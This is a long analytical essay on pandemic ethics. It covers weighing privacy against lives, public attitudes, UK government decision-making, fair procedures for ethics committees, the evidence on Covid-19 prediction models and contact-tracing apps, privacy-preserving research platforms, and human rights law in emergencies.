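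So the public may judge an ethics committee by how it describes the question. If the committee says it is weighing some patients' privacy against other patients' lives, people will probably want it to take its time, but if a software company is offering to pay for the records, a long discussion could itself cause a scandal. Yet the administrator's million dollars would also have treated patients who weren't named in the story, and many taboo trade-offs become tragic ones once someone asks what the money would buy. Outrage is a poor guide in such cases because it leads people to protect the patient they can see over the ones they can't.

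The research also suggests why people call privacy or life "inviolable" and then act as if it can be traded for other things. Tetlock and colleagues point out that what a community declares about its sacred values may differ from what its members choose. Refusing to compare a sacred value with other values can be a way of showing commitment to it. If Leslie's "equally inviolable principles" are sacred in this sense, a conflict between them will feel impossible to resolve, even though it may have a right answer.

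### What people said they would accept

In *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed hundreds of thousands of people in 15 countries during the pandemic. Many were willing to give up some civil liberties for better public health, especially if they felt at risk from the virus. Economically disadvantaged people were less willing. New information changed people's answers, and overall willingness fell as the pandemic went on before levelling off.

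*Citizens' Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, by Laszlo Horvath, Susan Banducci and Oliver James, reports a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between pairs of imaginary apps with randomly varied features. British participants preferred a centralised system run by the National Health Service (NHS) to a decentralised one, and reminding some of them about data breaches beforehand made no significant difference. Many developers had assumed that the public would want the decentralised design, so these participants apparently trusted the health service more than the developers expected. However, choosing between two imaginary apps takes less commitment than using one for months.

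People can also change their minds when they have time to learn about a problem. In *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care*, Bouthillier, Farmer and colleagues (2024) brought together 47 members of the public from Ontario and Quebec, none of whom worked in healthcare, for an online deliberation in 2022. Participants spent a day learning about triage from experts in intensive care, ethics and other fields. A week later, they spent half a day discussing how hospitals should share out beds in an extreme shortage.

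Ontario's and Quebec's triage protocols are stricter about prognosis than many people might expect. They rank patients by their risk of dying within 12 months of the critical illness. At the first level of triage, doctors don't start intensive care for patients whose risk is above 80 per cent. The limit falls to 50 per cent at the second level and 30 per cent at the third, where a patient with a 65 per cent chance of surviving the year could go without an intensive care bed. When patients are tied, Ontario chooses at random, while Quebec also considers stage of life and whether someone is a frontline health worker.

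In extreme conditions, the participants supported giving priority to patients with the best chance of survival. They thought a protocol was necessary to make decisions less arbitrary and to help the staff who had to make them. This seems to conflict with Everett and colleagues' finding that people distrusted leaders who gave young people priority for ventilators. But the Canadians had hours of explanation before judging a rule based mainly on survival, while Everett and colleagues' participants read a few lines before judging a person who favoured the young. The experts may also have influenced the Canadian group, since people who learn about triage from those who design and use protocols will hear good reasons for having one.

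None of these findings can show that a policy is right. Most people might accept a measure because its burdens fall on somebody else, and the disadvantaged people in Alsan and colleagues' surveys had reason to expect to bear some of them. A majority can also be mistaken about the facts, or indifferent to a small group such as people with learning disabilities. Answers that change with new information or the month of the survey are a poor basis for a permanent rule.

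Acceptance still matters because most public health measures depend on cooperation. A voluntary app does little if few people install it, and patients who distrust a hospital may conceal symptoms or stay away. Everett and colleagues cite studies from several countries in which people who trusted scientists, doctors and government were more likely to say they followed health advice. Public opinion is therefore evidence about what a policy will achieve. It can also reveal a harm that planners have missed, in which case they should consider the reason people give as well as how many give it.

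### How officials decided

The UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, has examined ministers' messages, meeting minutes and sworn evidence. Its second report, *Core decision-making and political governance*, published in November 2025, concluded that the country's four governments had done too little, too late. According to modelling the inquiry cited, locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave.

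The inquiry thought that the government's scientific advisers had given good advice very quickly, but that ministers had limited its usefulness by failing to state clear objectives. If ministers don't say how much deaths and missed schooling matter, advisers either guess or make the value judgement implicitly when they choose which figures to present. The inquiry also found that decision-makers had not adequately considered the foreseeable harm to vulnerable and disadvantaged people.

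Ministers had ethical advice available. An official committee had written an ethical framework for pandemic influenza in 2007, and the health department set up a Moral and Ethical Advisory Group in October 2019. But this did not settle who should make the hardest decisions. Simon Stevens, who ran NHS England in 2020, told the inquiry that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, had believed he should ultimately decide who lived and who died if hospitals were overwhelmed. Stevens wanted doctors to make such decisions, consulting patients as far as possible. Ministers never had to resolve the disagreement. Clinicians drafted a national tool for rationing intensive care in March 2020, but the NHS never issued it.

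Ethics advice can come late, as it did for England's first contact-tracing app. The chair of the app's ethics advisory board wrote to Health Secretary Matt Hancock on 24 April 2020 with six principles, including transparency and users' control over their data. A public trial began on the Isle of Wight 11 days later, so the main design choices came before the letter. The government abandoned that version in June, mainly for technical reasons.

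The UK had a framework for weighing values, but its ministers still did not tell their scientists what they were trying to achieve. This counts against the idea that governments fail to weigh values well only because they lack a framework. Better advice would not necessarily have led to better decisions, because ministers could have heard it and done the same.

Aid workers often have less support. *Preparing humanitarians to address ethical problems* (McGowan, Baxter and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the literature for Save the Children, after the charity's evaluations of its work on Ebola, cholera and yellow fever had raised concerns about moral distress among staff. An aid agency may have to decide whether to open a Covid-19 treatment centre without a reliable oxygen supply. The review found that many aid workers do not recognise such questions as ethical ones. The medical charity Médecins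 Sans Frontières has a 245-page guide to managing cholera outbreaks that does not mention ethics.

McGowan and colleagues agree with Leslie that a standard formula can settle few of these choices. They also recommend clear rules wherever managers can foresee a problem, so that frontline staff don't have to face it alone. Recommending rules is compatible with doubting formulas, because managers can reach a rule by argument and compromise.

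### Accountability for reasonableness

If people disagree about values and no formula can win them all over, they may still agree on a fair way to decide. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, developed this idea in the 1990s while studying how American health insurers decided which treatments to cover. They called it accountability for reasonableness, and it has four conditions. Applied to the hospital that wants to train a model on patients' records without their consent, they would require the following:

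- *Publicity.* The hospital publishes its decision and the reasons for it.
- *Relevance.* The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, such as survival or privacy. The researchers' wish to publish before a rival hospital would not qualify.
- *Revision and appeals.* Patients can challenge the decision, and the hospital reconsiders it when new evidence arrives.
- *Regulation.* Someone makes sure that the hospital meets the other three conditions.

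Daniels and Sabin respond to moral disagreement by proposing that people who lose the argument should at least be able to see that the decision rested on reasons they recognise, and to reopen it. People can accept this without ranking values in the same way, so it offers a way round one difficulty in Leslie's position, that a good formula might exist but nobody could justify it to everybody.

Hospitals in Toronto had reason to want such a procedure after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a related coronavirus. Thompson, Faith and colleagues (2006) say in *Pandemic influenza preparedness* that neglecting ethics during that outbreak had reduced public trust in health organisations, lowered staff morale and left people confused about their responsibilities. They wrote a framework for one hospital's influenza plan, and Ontario's health ministry included a version in the province's plan.

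The framework has five values for how decisions are made. Openness, reasonableness, responsiveness and accountability correspond roughly to Daniels and Sabin's conditions, and inclusiveness is an addition. For example, managers should ask staff for their views before redeploying them, and a hospital that postpones operations should have a formal way for people to object. Ten other values, including equity and the duty to provide care, guide what is decided.

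The framework had a weak start by its own standard of inclusiveness. Thompson and colleagues report that hospital planners, ethicists, public health specialists and ministry officials vetted it, but do not list patients among the reviewers.

In *Difficult trade-offs in response to COVID-19* (2021), Ole Norheim and colleagues again made the case for open decision-making, arguing that inclusive, transparent and accountable deliberation could make decisions about the pandemic more trustworthy and legitimate. Everett and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, since openness requires leaders to admit that they are accepting harm to some people. But participants in that experiment saw only a leader's verdict, so the results do not show how people react to a leader who has consulted others, published the evidence and offered an appeal.

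### Leslie's steps for research teams

Leslie turns the same procedural idea into five steps for people who build AI systems. One is to adopt a shared vocabulary of values. The others concern sharing data, thinking ahead about consequences, earning trust and protecting vulnerable groups.

He recommends using the "five safes", a checklist from the UK's Office for National Statistics, when sharing data. The hospital's ethics committee would ask whether the project is lawful and benefits the public, whether the researchers are properly trained, whether anyone could identify patients from the data, whether the computer system is secure, and whether the published results could reveal patients' identities. The first question requires a value judgement, and specialists could settle much of the rest while the committee considers it.

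To think ahead, teams should use a sequence Leslie calls "CARE & Act": consider the context, anticipate impacts, reflect on purposes, engage inclusively, and act responsibly. At the first stage, the hospital's team might notice that patients in an epidemic are frightened and exhausted, so even those who sign a consent form may not have chosen freely. At the second, it might ask what happens to patients whom the model wrongly marks as low-risk. It could then consult nurses and former patients to learn whether doctors would treat the prediction as advice or as an order.

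Leslie also thinks that researchers should be more open with the public when an emergency weakens the usual rules on consent. Patients who aren't asked for consent can't protect themselves by refusing, so the team should explain in plain language what it is doing, record its decisions so that others can trace them, and let independent advisers check its work. Openness makes up for only part of this lost protection, because it usually lets patients object only after the hospital has used their records.

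Leslie says that teams that follow the steps from the start will do better research without undue burdens. That may be true of keeping good records, which other scientists need in order to check the results. It is less plausible for inclusive consultation, which takes time from the same few people who are building the model and treating the patients, and Leslie does not measure how much.

### Fair procedures and unjust results

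A committee could publish its reasons, hear everyone and allow appeals, and still decide to put disabled patients last. Rawls's distinction between two kinds of fair procedure helps explain when this is a problem. A fair trial can convict an innocent person because guilt doesn't depend on what the jury decides, whereas any result of a fair lottery is just because there is no separate standard for who should win.

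The decision about the records partly resembles each of these. If using the records now and waiting for consent are "on a par" in Chang's sense, a fair procedure is as good a way as any to choose between them. But if the plan would expose psychiatric patients to blackmail, it wrongs them no matter how carefully the committee deliberated.

Thompson and colleagues added the ten values because they accept that ethical processes do not guarantee ethical outcomes. But they do not rank the values, and they say that a good process becomes more important when values conflict. The process that the values are meant to correct is therefore also meant to settle conflicts between them. This works well enough in easy cases, since a committee that discusses its plans openly will reject one that fails on equity and gains nothing elsewhere. In hard cases, the committee still has to use its own judgement.

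Leslie proposes legal limits that no committee can vote to remove. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar approach to triage in 2021. Such limits prevent some of the worst results but leave everything else to the procedure.

Unequal participation can also lead to an unjust result. Bouthillier and colleagues took care to recruit a varied group, but participants needed an internet connection and a day and a half to spare. Six of the 27 participants from Ontario reported functional limitations, but none of the 20 from Quebec did, although disabled people have much at stake in triage. A committee can reduce this problem by reserving places for the people most at risk and paying them for their time.

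### Finding time to deliberate

Some evidence supports the objection that emergencies leave no time for this kind of deliberation. A research group on humanitarian health ethics produced a six-step tool for aid workers, and McGowan and colleagues report that people who tested it generally found it helpful but worried about the time it took. McGowan and colleagues also found few published evaluations of practical ethics guidance, and none specific to outbreaks. Claims that good procedures build trust in an epidemic, or that they cause deaths through delay, therefore rely mostly on argument.

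Some of the delay is administrative, and institutions can reduce it beforehand. Reis (2024), an ethics officer at WHO, describes guidance from 2020 recommending that research ethics committees agree on a faster procedure in advance and switch to it when an emergency is declared. Its 20 recommendations include online meetings. Checklists set out the extra documents researchers will need, such as a data-sharing plan. Committees that prepare can still struggle. According to an evaluation of WHO's own ethics review committee, its arrangements for emergencies were good, but it had problems with timeliness and limited resources.

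Governments sometimes also have more time than they use. The British inquiry called February 2020 a lost month, because the danger was already clear and the governments did too little to prepare. By the last week of March, ministers had no time to ask the public and their ethical advisers how to weigh deaths against lost schooling, or who should have priority for intensive care, but they could have spent part of February doing so.

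When a decision can't wait, the hospital can make it provisionally. A small panel might approve the model within two days, with permission ending after three months unless a full committee that includes patients renews it. Leslie wants similar expiry dates for contact-tracing technology. Provisional approval works best when the hospital can undo the decision, for instance by withdrawing the model and deleting its copy of the records. It does little for patients whose records have leaked and nothing for someone who has died without a ventilator, so irreversible decisions most need a rule agreed before the emergency.

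### When no ethics committee sees the project

All of this assumes that a committee will review the project, but WHO warns in *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (July 2026) that this often won't happen. Many countries exempt studies from ethics review, or allow a quicker one, if the data are public or if researchers have removed or coded identifying details. A hospital that replaced patients' names with codes might therefore be able to train its model without asking the committee. WHO notes that such studies can still produce biased or false results and can infer sensitive facts about groups.

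Committees also tend to examine a project too early, before anyone knows its risks. This matters more for AI than for most medicines, because an AI product can reach the market within about 12 months of the research, while a new drug can take a decade. When a study covers several countries, each committee usually sees only its own part. Members may lack the expertise to question a model's design, and private companies may never submit their work. AI research is also easy to start, so some of the people doing it have no training in research ethics.

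Sending every exempt study to a committee would formally close the gap, but WHO fears that the number of applications could overwhelm the committees. It proposes sharing the work with other bodies. Those that control access to health data could check how researchers intend to use them, funders could set conditions for grants, and journals could refuse studies without adequate safeguards. In the hospital's case, the body that releases the records may be better placed than the ethics committee to stop misuse, because it can cut off access months after the project began. But if responsibility is divided, each body may assume another has asked the difficult questions. The report offers its proposals as considerations and a starting point, so institutions don't have to follow them.

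### Keeping value judgements with people

Governments can also use AI to help choose policies, which raises the question of how much of the weighing of values they should leave to it. WHO's *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026), a discussion paper for health ministries, describes good uses for AI in summarising research, forecasting hospital admissions and simulating proposed policies. It recommends that people treat the results as provisional and that "tasks requiring normative judgement and stakeholder engagement remain in human hands".

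According to the paper, AI systems may favour goals that are easy to measure, such as hospital days, over ones that are not, such as social cohesion. They may also overlook fairness or local culture when they compare policies. Delegating decisions to them can exclude the public and weaken trust. For example, an algorithm that the Dutch government used to assess childcare benefits led to racial profiling and unjust accusations against thousands of families.

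The recommendation is sensible but hard to apply, because technical choices include value judgements. Someone who sets a model to minimise hospital days, without counting loneliness at home, has already decided that a day in hospital matters more than a lonely day at home. An official who sees only the recommended policy and approves it has left that judgement to the model's designer.

WHO recommends investing in "decision dashboards that integrate cost-effectiveness and ethical criteria". If a dashboard combines those criteria into one score, it has to weight them, and a busy official may never notice the weights. The designers could instead display each outcome separately and show how the best policy changes with the weights. This takes longer to read, but the official can see which part of the decision is a value judgement.

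## What AI and contact-tracing projects delivered

When a hospital uses patients' records without their consent to develop an AI model, the expected benefit may never arrive. If the model fails, the patients have lost some of their privacy for nothing, and doctors who trust its predictions may send the wrong people home. So even someone who thinks saving lives can outweigh consent has to ask whether the model will save any. The ethics committee must decide before anyone has tested the model, with little evidence except the results of similar projects. Many such projects were tried during the Covid-19 pandemic, and much of their record is discouraging.

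### Prediction models for Covid-19

In March 2020 a group of statisticians and doctors began collecting every published model for detecting Covid-19 or predicting its course. They published the first results on 7 April in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) and kept updating them until 2022.

| Version of the review | Latest search | Models assessed | At low risk of bias |
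|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 March 2020 | 31 | 0 |
| First update | 7 April 2020 | 66 | 0 |
| Final | 17 February 2021 | 606 | 29 |

"Bias" here means statistical bias. A model at high risk of bias has flaws in its data or analysis that probably make it look more accurate than it will be with new patients. It doesn't necessarily discriminate against anyone, though it may if it was built on data from unrepresentative patients.

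The final version left out diagnostic models because by then most patients could get an ordinary test. Its 606 entries consist of 381 new models and 225 tests of existing models on new patients. Only seven of the new models were at low risk of bias. The other 22 low-risk entries were tests of existing models, all from a single study of 411 patients at one British centre.

Researchers usually reported good results. The typical model for patients with Covid-19 had a C index of 0.81, meaning it would rank a patient who had the outcome above one who did not 81 per cent of the time. But in the British study, the figures ranged from 0.56 to 0.78. One of the two best predictors of deterioration in that study was NEWS2, a bedside score from before the pandemic that uses measurements such as breathing rate and blood pressure. NEWS2 predicted deterioration one day ahead and the other model 14 days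 ahead, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, a hospital that already has such a score should ask how much a new model would add before it gives up anyone's privacy.

Models that read chest X-rays and CT scans did worse. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from January to October 2020 and found 2,212. They excluded most of the relevant papers because the methods were not documented well enough, examined 61 in detail, and found that none of the models in those 61 was fit for clinical use.

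### How haste produced the faults

Training a model to detect a disease also requires data from people without it, called controls, and early teams used whatever controls they could find. One team tested its model on scans of Covid-19 patients from China and controls from the United States, and reported a C index of 0.996. A model can do well on such a test by recognising differences between the two countries' scanners or patients. Roberts and colleagues found papers that used children as controls, so those models may have learned to tell children's lungs from adults'.

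Small samples led to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of the patients it was built on. The median new model in the final version of Wynants and colleagues' review used 414 patients, of whom 74 had the outcome it was meant to predict. One early team built a model of severe disease from 105 children in hospital, only eight of them severely ill, and got a perfect score when it tested the model on the same children.

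Some researchers also left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. This removes many patients with long illnesses and leaves mostly those who died or recovered quickly, two groups that are easier to tell apart.

Testing a model on patients from another hospital would have exposed many of these faults, but only 13 of the 61 imaging papers reported such a test. In one of the 13, the supposedly new images came from a public collection that included the team's training images. Anyone could contribute to some public collections, so researchers often couldn't be sure that a scan labelled "Covid-19" came from someone who had it.

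Much of this was to be expected in March 2020, when few hospitals outside China had many patients and most of those patients were still ill. Wynants and colleagues acknowledged the "severe time constraints", as Leslie noted at the time, but feared that overstretched doctors would adopt models that nobody had checked. Haste doesn't explain everything, though. In the final version, a quarter of the entries had adequate data and study design and fell short only in the statistical analysis, which a good statistician could have fixed without collecting more data.

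The earlier hospital example assumed that the model had a one in ten chance of working, so waiting three weeks for consent meant an expected loss of 0.6 lives. If the chance were seven in 381, the expected loss would be about 0.1 lives. The hospital should not use seven in 381 as its own odds, since a flawed model can still help some patients and a careful team will do better than average. But the committee has good reason to ask for a statistician on the team and a second hospital willing to test the model before it lets anyone override consent.

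Collecting less data is not always more respectful of patients. Four of the seven new models at low risk of bias were QCovid models, which estimate the general population's risk of hospital admission or death from Covid-19. Their developers used the records of about six million people registered with family doctors in the UK. A project that uses 400 patients' records without consent intrudes on far fewer people, but if the sample is too small to produce a working model, those patients lose privacy for no good reason.

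### The app in England and Wales

The best evidence for contact-tracing apps comes from the decentralised app that England and Wales launched on 24 September 2020, after the government abandoned its first version. Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, studied it up to the end of that year and estimated in two ways how many cases it prevented. About 16.5 million people, 28 per cent of the population, used it regularly, and it sent roughly 1.7 million warnings.

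The first estimate came from a model of the warnings' effect. About 6 per cent of the people who received a warning reported a positive test soon afterwards. The model used that share and the timing of the warnings, since somebody warned late has already infected others. It also assumed that quarantine prevented 61 per cent of the remaining transmission. The resulting estimate was 284,000 cases averted, with a range from 108,000 to 450,000. Six per cent of 1.7 million is about 100,000 infected people, so warning each of them must have prevented nearly three cases on average, most presumably further down the chain of infection.

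The assumption about quarantine is the weakest part. In one set of British surveys, only 11 per cent of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly, while in others the figure was above 80 per cent. In *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022) similarly had to combine the number of warnings in Canada with a range of plausible values for quarantine and the other unknowns.

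For their second estimate, Wymant and colleagues compared areas with different levels of app use. Areas with more users had fewer cases, but they were also more rural and less poor, and their residents may have been more careful. Case numbers from before the launch were already associated with later app use, which the app can't have caused. The researchers therefore compared only neighbouring areas with similar case numbers before the launch, which removed the earlier association. In these comparisons, each additional percentage point of users was associated with 2.3 per cent fewer cases. That implies the app averted 594,000 cases (range 317,000 to 914,000) in a period when nearly 1.9 million people tested positive.

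### What the comparison cannot separate

The second estimate is about twice the first. Areas with many users may have responded better to the November lockdown, in which case the second estimate includes the effects of other precautions. Or people may have kept their distance because they knew the app could send them into quarantine. The first estimate would miss that benefit because it counts only the effect of warnings. Wymant and colleagues think the truth probably lies between the two figures, but they could not tell how much of the users' caution the app had caused.

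A change to the software gives some evidence that the app itself had an effect. On 29 October 2020 the developers lowered the level of risk at which the app sent a warning. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, report that warnings per case rose 2.9-fold and the app's estimated effect rose 2.4- to 2.8-fold. The first method produces this increase almost automatically, because it calculates the effect from the warnings. The comparison of areas could have shown no increase, but it also found a larger effect after the change. If residents' caution had explained the whole effect, the new setting should have made little difference. But the lockdown and a more infectious variant arrived in the same weeks, so the effect of the change is hard to separate from theirs.

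The government could have tested the app better by releasing it in randomly chosen districts a few weeks before the others. Some districts would have had to wait for a tool that probably worked, but nobody knew in September 2020 whether it did, and a clear answer would have been useful in every later wave.

Kendall and colleagues estimate that the app averted about a million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (range 4,600 to 13,000) in its first year. They used only the method based on warnings, so these figures depend on the same guess about quarantine.

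The app also reduced people's liberty. It sent about seven million warnings in that year, or seven for each case averted. During the first three months, about 94 per cent of the people warned did not report a positive test soon afterwards. Some of them were infected without knowing it, because people without symptoms could not get a free laboratory test until spring 2021, but most of them probably stayed at home unnecessarily. In June and July 2021 the app sent so many warnings that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic", and the number of people with tracing switched on began to fall.

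Leslie doubted that an automatic alert could replace a human tracer, and Wymant and colleagues agree that it can't. But the app found 4.4 contacts for each user who agreed to share a positive result, compared with 1.8 for manual tracing, and the contacts it found were almost as likely to be infected as those found manually. Human tracing, Leslie's alternative, reached fewer contacts per case whenever cases surged, so the app was most useful then.

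The app's privacy protections made its effect harder to establish. The researchers had only anonymous totals, and according to *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* (Kendall, 2021), this left them very little data. Taken together, the two estimates imply that the autumn wave could have been anywhere from 5 to 48 per cent worse without the app. Privacy conflicts here with the public's interest in knowing whether a measure is worth having. Collecting more data from a small group of volunteers might have narrowed that range without reducing anyone else's privacy.

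### Australia's COVIDSafe

Australia adopted technology from Singapore's TraceTogether in April 2020. *COVID-19 apps in Singapore and Australia* reports that the prime minister, Scott Morrison, presented an app as a key requirement for leaving lockdown. About two million people downloaded the app, COVIDSafe, on the first day, and more than six million had done so by 1 June.

Researchers in New South Wales later compared COVIDSafe with ordinary contact tracing for every adult case in the state between May and November 2020. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness* summarises the results. The app detected 15 per cent of close contacts, and most of the people it identified were not close contacts. It found only 17 contacts whom human tracers had missed, out of roughly 24,000. Tracers also had to spend time working out which of its suggestions were correct.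 The government shut the app down in August 2022.

The same review describes a small test of TraceTogether in which 18 hospital doctors carried the app for ten days. The app detected none of the contacts recorded in the medical records. Wearable tags detected 97 per cent of them, but would have been impractical for a whole country.

The British app was decentralised and COVIDSafe was not, but the two cases differ in too many other ways to show that decentralised apps work and centralised ones don't. New South Wales had few infections and enough tracers to follow them up, so even a good app would have added little, while England had more cases than its tracers could handle. People with Covid-19 in New South Wales were also only half as likely to use the app as the general population. COVIDSafe does show that six million downloads are not evidence of a benefit. Low use also weakens the legal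 case for an app, and was one of the reasons Norway's regulator objected to that country's app.

### Police access to Singapore's tracing data

A project can also work as intended and still wrong the people who trusted it, if someone later uses their data for another purpose. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of TraceTogether, assured Singaporeans that the data would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 another minister, Desmond Tan, told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations under ordinary criminal procedure law. The police had already done so in a murder case. Balakrishnan said he had not been thinking of that law when he gave his assurance.

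After public criticism, Singapore's parliament passed an act in February 2021 that let police access contact-tracing data only when investigating seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape.

Catching a murderer is a strong reason to look at somebody's contacts, and many people might have accepted such an exception if Singapore's government had announced it at the start, but they had joined on other terms. By January 2021 most residents were using the app or an equivalent token. Leslie had reported fears of this kind of "surveillance creep" the year before. The episode also suggests that a promise to limit how data is used gives people little protection if a statute already allows other uses. The centralised design also gave the police a store of data to request, whereas with a decentralised app they might have had only a suspect's phone to search.

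### Research without seeing the records

OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, shows that better design can reduce a conflict between privacy and knowledge. Researchers at Oxford and elsewhere built it in response to the pandemic, and it now covers the family doctors' records of more than 99 per cent of people in England. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024), in *OpenSAFELY*, explain how it works:

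1. The records stay with TPP and EMIS, the two companies that already store them for family doctors. The companies pseudonymise them, replacing names with codes.
2. Researchers write their program on dummy data, which have the same structure as the records but describe nobody.
3. They send the program to the platform, which runs it on the real records and publishes a log of what it ran.
4. The researchers see only results, such as tables and graphs. Staff check these by hand before releasing them, in case a small number in a table could identify someone.

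Many secure research environments let approved researchers browse individual records on a remote screen. Researchers using OpenSAFELY never need to, so they have much less opportunity to look up a neighbour. Outsiders can also read the program and check whether the researchers did what they said. These safeguards partly meet two of the "five safes" that Leslie recommends, safe people and safe results, without relying entirely on the researchers' good character.

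The method also worked on the records of 57 million patients in *Changes in medication safety indicators in England throughout the covid-19 pandemic*. The researchers wrote one program, the platform ran it separately at each of the two companies, and the researchers then combined the results, so nobody had to gather all the records in one place.

OpenSAFELY does not obtain patients' consent. *Factors associated with deaths due to COVID-19 versus other causes* explains that in March 2020 the health secretary used existing legal powers to require organisations to process confidential patient information to protect public health. OpenSAFELY's design addresses most of the objection from patients who mainly fear that their records will be exposed, but not the objection from those who don't want to take part in research at all.

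The platform also has practical limits. It excludes free text, so researchers cannot use doctors' written notes. TPP's database is rebuilt every week as patients move and doctors correct old entries, so no one can repeat an earlier analysis on exactly the same data. Checking results by hand takes staff time, and it would be harder for the hospital's intensive care model than for a table of averages, because a complex model can retain details about patients in its training data. The approach also requires a few companies to hold nearly everyone's records electronically, as they already did in England, so a hospital with paper files can't adopt it in the middle of an outbreak.

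### AI in outbreak detection and the Ebola response

Systems that search for early signs of an outbreak are easier to justify ethically, because most of them use public reports. Leslie reported that one such system, BlueDot's, had a lead of nearly two weeks over WHO, but *How Will AI Shape the Future of Pandemic Response?* (Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2025) puts the lead at several days. BlueDot's system picked up the outbreak on 31 December 2019, and epidemiologists confirmed the signal before the company warned its clients. Wuhan's health authority published a notice about the cases that same day, so the software quickly detected a disease that local doctors had already found.

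Trump and colleagues list ten weaknesses in the response to Covid-19 that AI might help address, in areas from tracking hospital supplies to triage. Most of their examples show what the technology could do, and few include measurements of its effects. In triage, they expect AI to allocate resources "according to predetermined values", but someone would still have to choose those values, which is the hardest part.

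In October, WHO (2026) launched a strategy that aims for every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. *allAfrica's WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks (2026)* lists the means, including Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which uses AI to scan thousands of public sources every day. More than 125 states use the system. The present Ebola epidemic shows how far away the goal is, because test kits missed the virus and a faster search of news reports would not have fixed them.

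Faster disease surveillance can also spread mistakes. The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) describes exploratory research for the European Commission in which AI gathered scattered information about outbreaks faster than people could by hand. The Centre still wants human oversight before health agencies use such tools in practice. A false alarm can reduce a country's trade and tourism, so people should check a signal before acting on it.

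In October, Euronews' *La IA optimiza la respuesta contra el ébola en la RDC* (2026) reported that WHO and Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, were using AI to speed up the medical response to Ebola in the DRC. The report is evidence that people are using AI there, but not that patients get treatment sooner or that fewer of them die. Much of the work still depends on people. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Surveillance strengthens the Ebola response in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) counts following up alerts, investigating suspected cases and monitoring contacts among the main defences against the disease.

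The study of phone data that Sandle and Gavi describe, led from the DRC, is promising because it requires so little that even a modest improvement in forecasting could justify it. But the researchers analysed the early stages of the outbreak, and explaining how a disease has spread is easier than predicting where it will spread next. They could test the method properly by publishing each forecast before the cases appear and recording whether the laboratories and clinics that moved in response reached patients sooner. They would also need to check places with few phones or poor coverage, because people there leave little trace in the data, and a health ministry that followed the forecasts too closely could send laboratories to them last.

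## What human rights law allows and forbids in an emergency

Leslie says AI research must obey human rights law even in a pandemic. How much that law settles in advance depends on which texts are legally binding, whom they bind, and how many of their conditions require a judge to weigh competing values.

### Which texts bind, and whom

Treaties bind the states that ratify them. The most important one here is the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects rights including life, privacy and freedom of movement. It has more than 170 parties, including the DRC. A companion treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, covers health and science.

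Other texts guide governments and courts without binding them. In the best known, the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions in the International Covenant* (1985), legal experts set out when states may restrict rights under the first covenant. According to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, the principles quickly gained authority through UN bodies, and courts have drawn on them. WHO's 2016 guidance on ethics in infectious disease outbreaks gives health officials similar advice, such as choosing the least restrictive measure that will work. The International Commission of Jurists' *Principles and Guidelines on Human Rights and Public Health Emergencies* (2023), developed after Covid-19 with more than 150 contributors, add standards for digital surveillance.

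*International Law and Digital Disease Surveillance in Pandemics* (Villarreal, 2023) found no binding international rules on how states should trace contacts, with or without phones. A court may still use WHO's non-binding recommendations when judging whether a measure was suitable.

The covenants apply directly to ministries, public hospitals and other state bodies. If a private company trains a model on patients' records, the state has a duty to protect the patients from the company, mostly by passing and enforcing national laws, but the company itself does not break a treaty. Under the 2023 principles, the state is also responsible for a company that acts on its instructions or exercises governmental powers, so a health ministry could not escape its duties by hiring a contractor to run its tracing system.

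### Limitation, derogation and absolute rights

States may restrict most rights without a state of emergency if they meet certain conditions. Lawyers call such a restriction a limitation. For example, Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state limit freedom of movement by law where this is necessary for public health. Article 17, on privacy, lists no permitted grounds for restricting it. It forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference, and the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, counts disproportionate interference as arbitrary. A tracing system must therefore meet much the same conditions under either article.

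Derogation goes further by allowing a state, under Article 4, to suspend some of its duties during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Under the Siracusa Principles, the danger must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory, and must threaten people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the institutions that protect rights. The state must proclaim the emergency, tell the other parties which duties it has suspended and why, and end the suspension as soon as possible. WHO's declaration of an international emergency is not enough to justify derogation, because an outbreak can endanger a country's neighbours without threatening the life of the nation.

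*The Protection of Human Rights in Pandemics* (Dąbrowska-Kłosińska, 2021) describes the number of formal derogations in 2020 and 2021 as unprecedented. Some may have been unnecessary, because the Siracusa Principles rule out derogation where ordinary limitations would be enough. But derogation has one advantage for the public, because the government has to announce it and give reasons, whereas it can introduce a limitation while attracting much less attention.

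The Siracusa Principles also require an emergency measure to respond to an actual or imminent danger, not just a potential one. This standard is awkward for epidemics, because action does the most good early, when the evidence is weakest. The International Commission of Jurists' more permissive principles let a state act as a precaution when the evidence is inconclusive but the possible harm is serious, provided that the state chooses the least restrictive adequate measure, publishes its medical reasons, involves the public and keeps reviewing the decision.

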